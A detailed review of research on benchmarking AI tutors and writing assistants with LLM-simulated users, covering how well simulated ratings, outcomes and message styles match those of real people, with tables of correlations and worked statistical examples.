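A net gain can also hide harm. Llama 3.1 70B turned 200 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected 188 answers but made 75 right ones wrong, for a gain of 7.48 points. For a school, the number of right answers made wrong may matter as much as the number corrected.

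The best teacher was the same model as the student, which might have given it an advantage, so Shi and colleagues repeated part of the test with two other students, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Nemo. The gains were smaller, but the three teachers they compared ranked in the same order. The researchers also showed human educators 50 pairs of conversations, and in each pair only one conversation had led to a gain. The educators rated the successful conversations 7.38 out of 10 on average and the others 6.41, and did not notice any teacher revealing an answer.

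The design lacks a control for having a second try. The teacher knows when the first answer was wrong, and asking "are you sure?" may be enough to make the student drop it. Comparing the results with those of a teacher that could send only that message would show how much of the gain comes from the prompt to reconsider.

An outcome measure can also score a single reply. *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) used a model to predict whether the student's next message would be correct, and had GPT-4o rate the tutor's reply from 1 to 10. Replies from GPT-4o and from a small model trained to imitate human tutors had almost the same predicted chance of a correct response, 49% and 47%, but their ratings were 9.40 and 4.73. A tutor can also raise the predicted chance by asking something trivial, such as "what is 20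 − 5?", so this measure needs to be paired with a rating of the teaching.

### Scoring one rule at a time

*SIT-Eval* replaces the overall rating with 12 rules for tutors. For example, a tutor should ask one leading question at a time, ask for clarification when a message is ambiguous, and accept a correct final answer without demanding every step. At each turn, the simulated student performs one of nine actions, chosen at random with equal probability. It might make a mistake, panic, change the subject or write only "I don't understand". The rater, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first checks that the student performed the action. Then, with the problem's full solution in its prompt, the rater decides whether the tutor followed each rule that applies.

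The researchers tested this rater on 500 conversations where they had told the tutor to follow a rule in half of its replies and break one in the other half. The rater was right in 84.4% of 3,145 decisions. Its accuracy ranged from 72% for adapting an explanation to 100% for responding to emotions. It was too strict more often than too lenient. This check is harder than comparing averages with human ratings because it shows which decisions the rater gets wrong.

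The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, following the rules 82% of the time when its prompt included them. When a student wrote something unclear, most tutors guessed what it meant, and even the best asked for clarification only 47% of the time.

Separate scores for each rule also show differences that don't appear in an average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a short prompt and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the full rules both scored 73% overall.

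| Type of rule | Claude Sonnet 4.5, short prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full rules |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding with questions | 68% | 83% |
| Clarifying ambiguity | 2% | 31% |
| Ending the problem properly | 63% | 31% |

A developer could decide what to fix from this table, but not from a score of 73% alone. The transcripts behind a low score are also worth reading. For example, GPT-5 did worse with the full rules than with the short prompt, mainly because it returned empty replies in 265 of 650 turns.

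Since Claude was both a tutor and the rater, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the two best tutors again. Claude still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 84.3% to 79.0%, a smaller gap than the nine points in the main results. The difference could reflect some favouritism by either rater, but not enough to change the order.

Making each situation equally likely provides enough examples of rare ones, but it makes the overall score a poor predictor of everyday performance. A school whose pupils seldom change the subject should give that situation less weight. The rules reflect one tradition of teaching through questions, and the researchers acknowledge that following them is not the same as producing learning.

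### Eighteen assistants in 2025

In their final benchmark, Dou and colleagues tested 18 assistants using their best simulators, GPT-4o for the students and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the writers. All the assistants ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, so the results understate what some could do even at the time. Eight of the assistants appear below.

| Assistant | Tutoring: interaction | Tutoring: correct answers | Writing: interaction | Writing: document |
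|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.89 | 90% | 9.08 | 8.96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.70 | 90% | 9.10 | 8.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.71 | 82% | 9.10 | 8.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.87 | 76% | 9.08 | 8.47 |
| GPT-4o | 8.84 | 76% | 9.02 | 8.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.36 | 48% | 9.02 | 8.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.48 | 46% | 8.82 | 7.53 |
| Phi-3 medium | 6.35 | 51% | 5.57 | 7.50 |

GPT-5 came first overall, but the interaction ratings for writing barely distinguish the assistants. Seventeen of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10. With 51 conversations each, one extra point in one conversation raises an assistant's score by 0.02. The document ratings are a better starting point for a developer choosing between good writing assistants, since they place Llama 3.1 8B almost a point and a half below GPT-5, compared with only a quarter of a point in the interaction ratings.

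In tutoring, the three highest interaction ratings went to OpenAI models, and an OpenAI model served as both student and rater. The earlier test for self-preference covered only the nine older assistants, so it cannot rule out a preference for OpenAI's newer models. Two of the three also had fewer correct answers than several lower-rated tutors, but these differences are uncertain because a score of 82% on 50 problems has a standard error of about five percentage points.

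The low share of correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro may not mean that it taught badly. With the short prompt in *SIT-Eval*, it followed the rule against revealing new information 79% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5. The two benchmarks used different problems and prompts, but the results are consistent with simulated students reaching more correct answers when tutors tell them more. A leak rate for each of the 18 tutors would have helped test this explanation.

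## Checking the ratings against those of real users

A simulated benchmark's scores are useful only if real users would have given similar ones. Dou and colleagues tested this on the nine older assistants that their workers had used. A simulated user brought each worker's problem or document to the same assistant, and GPT-4o rated the conversation. The researchers then measured how closely GPT-4o's ratings followed the workers' own.

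### Two correlations and three levels

They mainly used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the ratings and compares only their order. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items ranked and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Pearson's correlation uses the ratings themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line:

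r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a rating from people, y is the matching rating from simulated conversations, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

Pearson's and Spearman's correlations can differ widely. Suppose people rate three tutors 5.0, 8.0 and 8.2, and the ratings from simulated conversations are 5.0, 8.2 and 8.0. Pearson's correlation is 0.99, because the weak tutor is far below the others in both sets. Spearman's is only 0.5, because the two good tutors have swapped places. The 0.99 would not help a developer choose between the two good tutors.

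Dou and colleagues calculated the correlations at three levels of detail. The first used single conversations, 427 in tutoring and 459 in writing. The second used averages for the 27 groups also used to choose the rater, such as one tutor at one difficulty level. The third used one average for each of the nine assistants. The researchers rely mainly on the 27 groups, because single conversations are noisy and nine averages give little detail. Some groups are small, though, with at most eight conversations per tutor about level-3 problems.

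### What the profiles added

At group level, the best profiles raised Spearman's correlation with real users' ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. The lower figures are for a simulator that had only the role prompt and a private thought. The table gives the results for interaction ratings. Every row after the first includes the private thought.

| Prompt | Tutoring: single | Tutoring: groups | Tutoring: assistants | Writing: single | Writing: groups | Writing: assistants |
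|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Role and private thought | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| With length range | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| With knowledge or preferences | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| With interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| With full profile | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
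| With full profile and length range | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Interaction style alone worked best for tutoring, but Dou and colleagues recommend the full profile for writing. They argue that a maths problem has a fixed goal, so the conversation depends mostly on how the student responds, while a writer also has to supply facts and preferences.

The case for a full profile is weak in writing, however. When the simulator was given only two numbers, the range of the real user's message lengths, the correlation was 0.707, against 0.704 with the full profile of several pages. The private thought made a bigger difference than either, raising the correlation from 0.26 to 0.55, although it also made the messages longer and less like those of real writers.

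For single conversations, no version reached 0.4 in either task. A simulated conversation is therefore only a weak predictor of how a particular person would rate an assistant.

In tutoring, the profiles did not improve the correlation at the level of whole assistants. It was already 0.97 without a profile, which with nine tutors means that two pairs of neighbours swapped places and everything else matched. With the interaction profile, it was 0.88. In writing, the correlations at this level ranged from 0.17 to 0.47 across all the profiles and length ranges tested, so the simulators barely reproduced the workers' order.

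The writing results look much better when measured by Pearson's correlation. At group level it was 0.87 without a profile and 0.88 with the full one, so the improvement from the profile almost disappears. For the nine assistants, it was between 0.86 and 0.96. In tutoring, it was highest for the full profile with a length range, at 0.78, compared with 0.72 for interaction style alone. The best profile therefore depends partly on the measure.

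### How certain the improvement is

Dou and colleagues tested whether the improvements in interaction ratings and outcomes were statistically significant in both tasks. For ratings on the 1 to 10 scale, they used Williams' test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, here the workers' ratings. For correct answers in tutoring, they used McNemar's exact test, which uses only the conversations where one simulator matched the real student's result and the other did not. All four improvements were significant, three with p below 0.01 and one with p below 0.05.

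These tests compare the simulator that had a private thought with the best of eight versions that had profiles. The researchers picked that version using the same data, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would on new conversations.

The exact correlations are also uncertain. A standard approximation that treats the 27 groups as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.90 for the tutoring correlation of 0.77. The true interval is probably wider, because each assistant appears in three groups. The data don't show whether 0.77 is really higher than the 0.74 and 0.75 for other profiles. *AutoSim* (2026), which simulates users of search systems, has similar uncertainty. Its ranking of only twelve systems had a Kendall's τ (another rank correlation) of 0.66 with the official ranking, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.90.

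### Whether the outcomes match

For tutoring outcomes, the researchers checked whether the simulated student got the right answer when the real student did and failed when the real student failed. They calculated one F1 score for correct answers and another for failures, then averaged the two.

| Prompt | F1 for correct answers | F1 for incorrect answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0.793 | 0.498 | 0.646 |
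| Role and private thought | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.609 |
| With interaction style | 0.756 | 0.577 | 0.666 |

The simulated student with the interaction profile scored 0.666, only 0.02 higher than the simplest simulator, a plain role prompt, which scored 0.646. The significance test compares the profile's score with 0.609, not with 0.646. With the profile, the simulated student failed more often where real students failed, but succeeded slightly less often where they succeeded.

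A simulated student that always answered correctly would match the F1 of 0.793 for correct answers almost exactly, scoring 0.79, because about 66% of the real students answered correctly. It would score 0 on incorrect answers, so the column for incorrect answers is more informative.

The profiles helped more with documents. When the simulator had a full profile, the correlation between the ratings of documents from simulated and real conversations rose from 0.70 to 0.81 for the groups and from 0.57 to 0.90 for the nine assistants. The correlation for interaction ratings with the same profile was only 0.37. Adding a length range reduced both document correlations to about 0.63, perhaps because a writer who has to be brief leaves out details that the document needs.

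A developer comparing writing assistants should therefore give more weight to the document ratings than to the interaction ratings, which may be less reliable because the simulated writers tend to thank every assistant. In customer-service tests, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated users gave uniformly positive feedback where real users expressed dissatisfaction. It also found that automatic checks of success were unrelated to the quality people perceived, which is a good reason to check ratings and outcomes separately.

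### How one weak assistant affects the result

The gap between the two correlations for writing comes largely from one assistant. The following calculation is not in the paper but uses its published averages. Eight assistants appear in both the human study and the final benchmark of 18, so their interaction ratings from people can be compared with those from simulated conversations.

| Assistant | Tutoring: people | Tutoring: simulated | Writing: people | Writing: simulated |
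|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.84 | 8.45 | 9.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 8.47 | 9.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.18 | 7.70 | 8.82 | 8.86 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 8.53 | 9.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 8.63 | 8.98 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.49 | 8.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 8.67 | 8.82 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 5.92 | 5.57 |

In tutoring, seven of the eight are in exactly the same order both times. The exception is Llama 3.1 70B, which came third with people and sixth in simulation. That is a difference of three ranks, and the three tutors it dropped behind each moved up one. The sum of the squared differences is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so

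ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (8 × 63) = 0.86.

The same calculation for writing gives −0.17, adjusted for the tie between GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2. The next table adds Pearson's correlation, the ratings of finished documents, and the results without Phi-3 medium.

| Ratings | Spearman | Pearson | Spearman without Phi-3 medium | Pearson without Phi-3 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, interaction | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
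| Writing, interaction | −0.17 | 0.98 | −0.76 | −0.82 |
| Writing, documents | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Phi-3 medium is rated about three points below every other writing assistant in both columns, and this gap alone produces the Pearson correlation of 0.98. Without Phi-3 medium, the correlation becomes strongly negative. Among the other seven assistants, the two Llama models had the highest ratings from people and the lowest in simulation.

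People's average ratings of the seven good assistants differ by at most 0.37 points, and each average comes from 51 conversations, so another group of workers might well have ranked them differently. These results therefore don't justify reversing the simulator's ranking, but the 0.98 is no evidence that the simulator can rank good writing assistants.

The two sets of ratings also come from different conditions. Workers chose their own tasks, while the benchmark gave every assistant the same tasks. The workers used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the benchmark tested the November version. Leaving out GPT-4o hardly changes the writing interaction result, which becomes −0.14.

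### Profiles taken from the conversations being matched

The profiles and length ranges in the main test came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulator had to match. This information would not be available for a new user.

Besides helping the simulator sound like the right person, the interaction profile may carry information about how well the assistant performed. It describes the user's confidence, emotions and response to corrections, which all depend partly on the assistant. Suppose a weak tutor gives a worker muddled explanations, and the worker asks for clarification five times and becomes frustrated. The profile then describes a student who often asks for clarification and gets frustrated. The simulated student behaves this way with the same tutor, and the rater takes the frustration as a sign of poor tutoring. The simulated rating then matches the real one partly because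 the profile contained information about the tutor's performance. Interaction style is the part of the profile most exposed to this problem, and it is also the part that did best in tutoring.

Nobody has measured how much of the rise from 0.61 to 0.77 comes from this leakage. One test would be to give each assistant the profiles of people who had talked to a different assistant. If the correlation stayed at 0.77, leakage would explain little of the rise.

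Some of the evidence avoids this problem. The simulator without a profile used nothing from the real conversations except the notes writers made beforehand, and it still reached 0.97 for the nine tutors. The final benchmark used one fixed set of profiles for all 18 assistants, so no profile could favour or harm a particular assistant. The rank correlation of 0.86 for the eight tutors above therefore does not depend on this kind of leakage. Finer details, such as how a tutor does at each difficulty level, may depend on the profiles.

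Newer methods have the same weakness. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) converts a finished conversation into a set of numbers, and then into written instructions for a simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that replaying a past session does not show whether the simulator can predict what the user will do.

Their results also show that a profile can reduce agreement with real users. In customer-service tasks where real users succeeded 61% of the time, a Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite simulator without a profile missed that rate by 21 percentage points. The gap grew to 32 points with profiles extracted by an earlier method, RealUserSim, and shrank to 12 with profiles extracted by their own method.

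### The limit set by the rater

Even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1. If it reproduced every message the real users wrote, it would recreate the real conversations, and GPT-4o's ratings of those reached correlations of 0.83 for tutoring and for documents and 0.89 for interaction in writing. These figures are therefore a sensible limit to expect, although a simulator could exceed them by luck.

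By this standard, a better simulator could raise the 0.77 in tutoring only slightly, at least with the same rater. The gap in writing is larger, from 0.70 to 0.89.

The low agreement for single conversations may also come more from the ratings than from the simulated messages. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had simulators based on Gemma 3 read SimulatorArena's real conversations and rate the assistant after each reply. Averages of these ratings correlated with the workers' ratings at only 0.38 to 0.44 in tutoring and 0.07 to 0.34 in writing. These are small models, and GPT-4o may do better. But even when reading the real tutoring conversations, they did only slightly better than a GPT-4o simulator rating conversations it had simulated, whose correlations reached 0.38.

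A rater's errors can also favour one kind of assistant. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* found that models give higher ratings than learners do to highly detailed feedback with many symbols. A tutor that fills its replies with notation could therefore score higher with simulated students than with real ones.

### Which model should play the user

Dou and colleagues repeated the test with five models as simulators, using the interaction profile for tutoring and the full profile for writing. The tutoring outcome in the table is the average F1, and the other figures are Spearman correlations for the 27 groups.

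| Simulator | Tutoring: interaction | Tutoring: outcome | Writing: interaction | Writing: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The researchers chose GPT-4o for tutoring and Gemini 2.0 Flash for writing, but most of these differences are well within the uncertainty of a correlation over 27 groups. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it extracted the profiles and rated the conversations, and because the list of attributes came from comparing its simulated messages with real ones. The newer Claude model did worse than the older one in tutoring but better in writing, so a newer model is not necessarily a better simulator.

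Two simulators can also agree with each other more than either agrees with people. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, ranked assistants twice, once with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user and once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. A second simulator can help check odd results from the first, but it cannot replace a comparison with people.

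### Tests with newer models

The closest repetition of the tutoring test so far is *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which collected 705 conversations in which people asked for help with level-5 MATH problems or questions from professional fields. A pretest sorted the participants into novice, intermediate and advanced users. Each then had three conversations, either one per teaching strategy or one per model (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro).

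The researchers compared the strategies or models in pairs and kept the 22 comparisons in which people's interaction ratings clearly differed. They then checked how often each simulator favoured the same strategy or model as people did. Random guessing would match people's preference in 11 of the 22 comparisons on average.

| Simulator | Comparisons right |
|---|---|
| Role and level of knowledge | 15 (68%) |
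| With private thought | 14 (64%) |
| With private thought and profile | 16 (73%) |
| KnowSim, which updates the user's knowledge after each reply | 17 (77%) |

The simulator with a profile follows SimulatorArena's design, but Lee and colleagues invented the profiles instead of extracting them from the conversations, so no information from the conversations leaked into its result. The profile still seems to help, but only by two comparisons out of 22, and KnowSim beats the simulator with a profile by only one. These results are consistent with the 2025 study, but they don't establish how much a profile helps.

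Agreement also depended on how much the user knew. Across all its measures in maths, KnowSim favoured the same side as novices in all 13 comparisons, but it did no better than chance for intermediates. The researchers suggest that novices mainly care about whether they are making progress, which KnowSim tracks, while people who know more also judge an assistant on other things.

Kantharuban and Mueller reran SimulatorArena's writing task with three simulator models, including GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. They scored both the real and the simulated conversations with the benchmark's model-based rater and measured the average difference in points.

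| Comparison | Documents | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| RealUserSim and the real user | 4.93 to 6.06 | 1.39 to 2.21 |
| Their method and the real user | 2.21 to 3.55 | 1.33 to 1.48 |
| Two people doing the same task | 0.85 to 1.48 | 0.87 to 1.50 |

With their method, the interaction scores were as close to the real user's as another person's were. This is fairly easy to achieve when most writing assistants get similar interaction ratings. The document scores were much further from the real user's. A difference of five or six points on a ten-point scale probably means that many of RealUserSim's conversations never produced a proper document. These figures measure errors in single conversations, not whether the simulated ratings would rank the assistants correctly.

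*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both levels in casual conversation, using profiles that could not contain leakage. The researchers invited back 530 people who had described their values and preferences two years earlier, and asked them to talk to and rank four versions of a Llama model. GPT-4o played each person, using the old profile, and held its own conversations with the same four versions before ranking them.

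The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as real users did, and their estimates of the models' strengths had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with those from real users. For individuals, the simulator did little better than guessing, picking the person's favourite model in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings, given in the same session, agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of cases. When GPT-4o was given the person's real conversations instead, it picked the favourite in 40.1% of cases but swapped the top two models in the overall ranking.

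Training an assistant to satisfy simulated users can also fail to make real users prefer it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), real writers chose an assistant trained with a prompted simulator over the untrained version 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from human messages 58.1% of the time.

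Classroom use can reveal problems that a simulation cannot produce. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) describes a tutor that adapts to its estimate of a student's mental load and motivation. Its developers first tested it on synthetic learners, whose states came from the same family of formulas the tutor used to estimate them. Real students then complained that the tutor's support was too rigid and that it praised them too often.

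### Which decisions the ratings can support

A developer can reasonably use simulated users to rule out an assistant as weak as Phi-3 medium, or to notice that a new prompt has made a tutor much worse. The evidence is better for tutors than for writing assistants, and for writing assistants it is better for ratings of the documents than for ratings of the interaction. The evidence does not support using scores of 8.89 and 8.87 to choose GPT-5 over GPT-4.1 as a tutor, or using simulated users to predict what a particular student will think of either.

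When two assistants are this close, a small human study may not show which is better either. Fifty conversations with each would cost about $1,100 at SimulatorArena's overall rate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about two points, which would fit how much pairs of workers disagreed, a gap of less than about 0.8 points between the average ratings could still be due to chance. With a gap that small, it makes more sense to choose on price, speed or how often the tutor gives away the answer.

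## Checking whether the messages read like a person's

Ratings can agree with people's partly because of the rater, the profile or luck, even if the simulator doesn't behave like a person. Researchers therefore also compare the simulated messages with real ones. They can ask a judge to pick which of two conversations involves the real user, have a judge score the resemblance, or count how often each kind of behaviour occurs across hundreds of conversations.

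### Picking the human

Dou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. In the pick-the-human test, a form of Turing test, GPT-4o read one conversation with a real user and one with a simulated user and had to pick the one with the real user. A judge that can't tell them apart is right half the time, so the ideal result is 50%. Models often favour one position, so the researchers ran each comparison twice with the order swapped. If GPT-4o chose the same position both times, they kept the choice it was more confident about. GPT-4o also scored how similar the writing style and interaction style were from 1 to 5, where 5 means nearly indistinguishable.

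The table gives the similarity scores and how many percentage points the pick-the-human result is from 50%, where fewer is better. Every row after the first includes the private thought.

| Prompt | Tutoring: writing style | Tutoring: interaction | Tutoring: distance | Writing: writing style | Writing: interaction | Writing: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 2.20 | 2.48 | 17.8 | 2.88 | 3.04 | 34.9 |
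| Role and private thought | 2.25 | 2.41 | 12.8 | 2.73 | 2.81 | 38.0 |
| With length range | 2.60 | 2.74 | 12.1 | 2.81 | 2.95 | 10.6 |
| With knowledge or preferences | 2.18 | 2.21 | 19.6 | 2.65 | 2.88 | 37.3 |
| With interaction style | 2.50 | 2.86 | 14.5 | 3.02 | 3.18 | 24.3 |
| With full profile | 2.69 | 2.68 | 15.6 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 31.8 |
| With writing style and length range | 2.80 | 2.81 | 5.1 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 13.6 |
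| With full profile and length range | 2.74 | 2.79 | 13.6 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 11.4 |

The interaction profile cut simulated students' messages from 89.5 words to 23.5, closer to the human 15.5, and raised the similarity of their interaction style from 2.41 to 2.86. But these students were no harder for GPT-4o to tell from people, and the distance rose from 12.8 to 14.5. In the writing task, the same profile reduced the distance from 38.0 to 24.3, while a length range alone reduced it to 10.6.

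The 12.8 is a distance from 50% in either direction. GPT-4o could have been right 62.8% of the time, or it could have been right 37.2% of the time, which would mean it usually mistook the simulator for the person. Even 62.8% is low when the simulated messages are almost six times as long as the real ones. A program that always picked the conversation with the shorter messages as the real one would probably have done better, so GPT-4o may be a weak judge.

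The studies with human judges cover other tasks. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents, four people compared 156 pairs of sessions and chose the simulated user 46% of the time, with a 95% interval of 40.5% to 51.6%. *PersonaForge* (2026) showed judges one transcript at a time from sessions with AI agents. They took 72% of the simulated users for human, and 75% of the real ones. With only 16 transcripts of each kind, the three-point gap means little. Such a test needs real transcripts as a control because judges don't take every real user for human. People asking for changes to code may give a judge fewer clues than a confused student would.

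### Why the most human-like simulator may not rate best

In tutoring, simulated students with a writing-style profile and a length range came closest to 50%, meaning GPT-4o had the most trouble telling them from people. Their ratings had a group-level correlation of 0.63 with real users' ratings, barely above the 0.61 for students without a profile. Students with only an interaction-style profile reached 0.77, but GPT-4o could tell them from people more easily. In the writing task, the full profile had one of the best correlations, 0.70, and a distance of 31.8.

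Both results can be true because a simulator that is equally polite to every tutor doesn't change how they rank. If its constant thanks raise three tutors' ratings from 6, 7 and 8 to 7, 8 and 9, the rank correlation with the true ratings is still 1. A writing-style profile can make a message look human without affecting whether the student follows an explanation. The knowledge profile, by contrast, made the messages longer and gave them the lowest interaction similarity in tutoring, but the correlation rose to 0.70, perhaps because the student's specific gaps gave good tutors something to address.

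Realism and rating agreement may still be related. The next table shows Spearman's correlation between each measure of realism and group-level rating agreement across all eleven versions of the prompt. These correlations are not in the paper but were calculated from its published results.

| Measure of realism | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-the-human result | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Similarity of interaction style | 0.56 | 0.32 |

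With eleven versions, a correlation below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance, and the versions share most of their prompts. The figures don't show that any one realism test predicts good ratings in both tasks. A team that wants to rank assistants should therefore choose its simulator by rating agreement and use realism tests to find the simulator's flaws.

### Assistants in the role of users

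Dou and colleagues blame the model's long, polite messages on habits of completeness, courtesy and cooperation that it learned in its training as an assistant. A role prompt is an instruction to behave differently, but it doesn't remove these habits.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The model read 720 real dialogues and reflected on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. The researchers recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text, and averaged the difference:

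v = average of (h_user − h_assistant)

They then added this "user role vector" to the activations while the model wrote:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the original activation, ‖h‖ is its size and α sets the strength of the change. The researchers asked the model for an opening request without telling it to act as a user, and a judge scored how user-like the request was from 1 to 5. With α at 0.3, the average score rose from 1.51 to 3.76. Pushing in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. The vector also pointed modestly away from most of the 20 assistant traits they tested, including cooperativeness.

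These results support the usual explanation because they show that the model represents the two roles differently and that this difference affects its style. They don't show how the difference arose. Comparing the same model before and after its training as an assistant would be a more direct test.

In SimulatorArena's tutoring task, strengthening the user role made the writing style more realistic but exaggerated the behaviours in the profiles by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users. In a separate test on 735 real conversations, the model had to predict when the user would leave. With the strongest setting, it predicted an exit in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it identified the right turn no more than 5.9% of the time at any setting.

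### The "easy mode" in customer service

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a customer-service study from March 2026, shows how these habits make a test easier. In the study, 451 people played customers by following written instructions, and 31 simulators did the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The table compares the people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

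| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

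The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The researchers call this an "easy mode", because the simulators volunteer information and put up with mistakes. The word lists behind the table are approximate, and the counts cover all messages, not just those that follow an agent's error. The participants were playing a role, and someone whose purifier had really broken might be less patient.

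To compare a simulator with people on one behaviour, the researchers calculate

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. For polite words, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The overall index averages four groups of such scores with one score for task success and one for survey ratings.

Telling a simulator to be less helpful can correct one behaviour and make another worse. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Builders should therefore measure all the behaviours again after each change to the prompt.

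Newer models have not removed the problem. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of customer-service tasks when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. They give 63.6% for real users, the same figure as in the March study. If they reused that result, the real users were talking to GPT-5.2, and part of the gap reflects a better agent.

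### Comparing whole distributions

In May 2026, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* introduced realsim, a framework for comparing whole sets of conversations instead of judging them one at a time. It covers eight dimensions of users' messages:

- their intent and their feedback to the assistant;
- the emotion, personal details and knowledge they reveal;
- their length, their vocabulary and readability, and their errors.

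The researchers selected about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, including 54 about writing emails and 72 about education and learning. They summarised each user's task, and seven simulators attempted it with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. Six of the simulators came from three models that each played the user in two ways, once as simply "a human user" and once with a persona suited to the task. The seventh was UserLM.

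For dimensions with categories, such as feedback, the researchers measured the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i among real and simulated users. If 10% of real messages and 50% of simulated ones praise the assistant, and the rest contain no feedback, D is 40 percentage points. The table gives D for feedback and personal details.

| User | Words per conversation | Turns | Feedback: D | Personal details: D |
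|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 7.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 418 | 7.0 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini with persona | 524 | 6.3 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 5.0 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with persona | 2,102 | 7.0 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 4.3 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 with persona | 412 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 22.7 |

The personas hardly affected feedback but made the models disclose personal details much less realistically, probably because they used whatever the persona contained. With a persona, GPT-5.2 wrote 14 times as many words as real users. It matched their average number of turns but not the distribution.

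The results for each domain are useful for building simulated writers. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly asked the assistant to write or change something, while GPT-4o mini more often asked for advice, such as how to improve a CV. An assistant tested with that simulator would be scored more on its advice than on its drafts.

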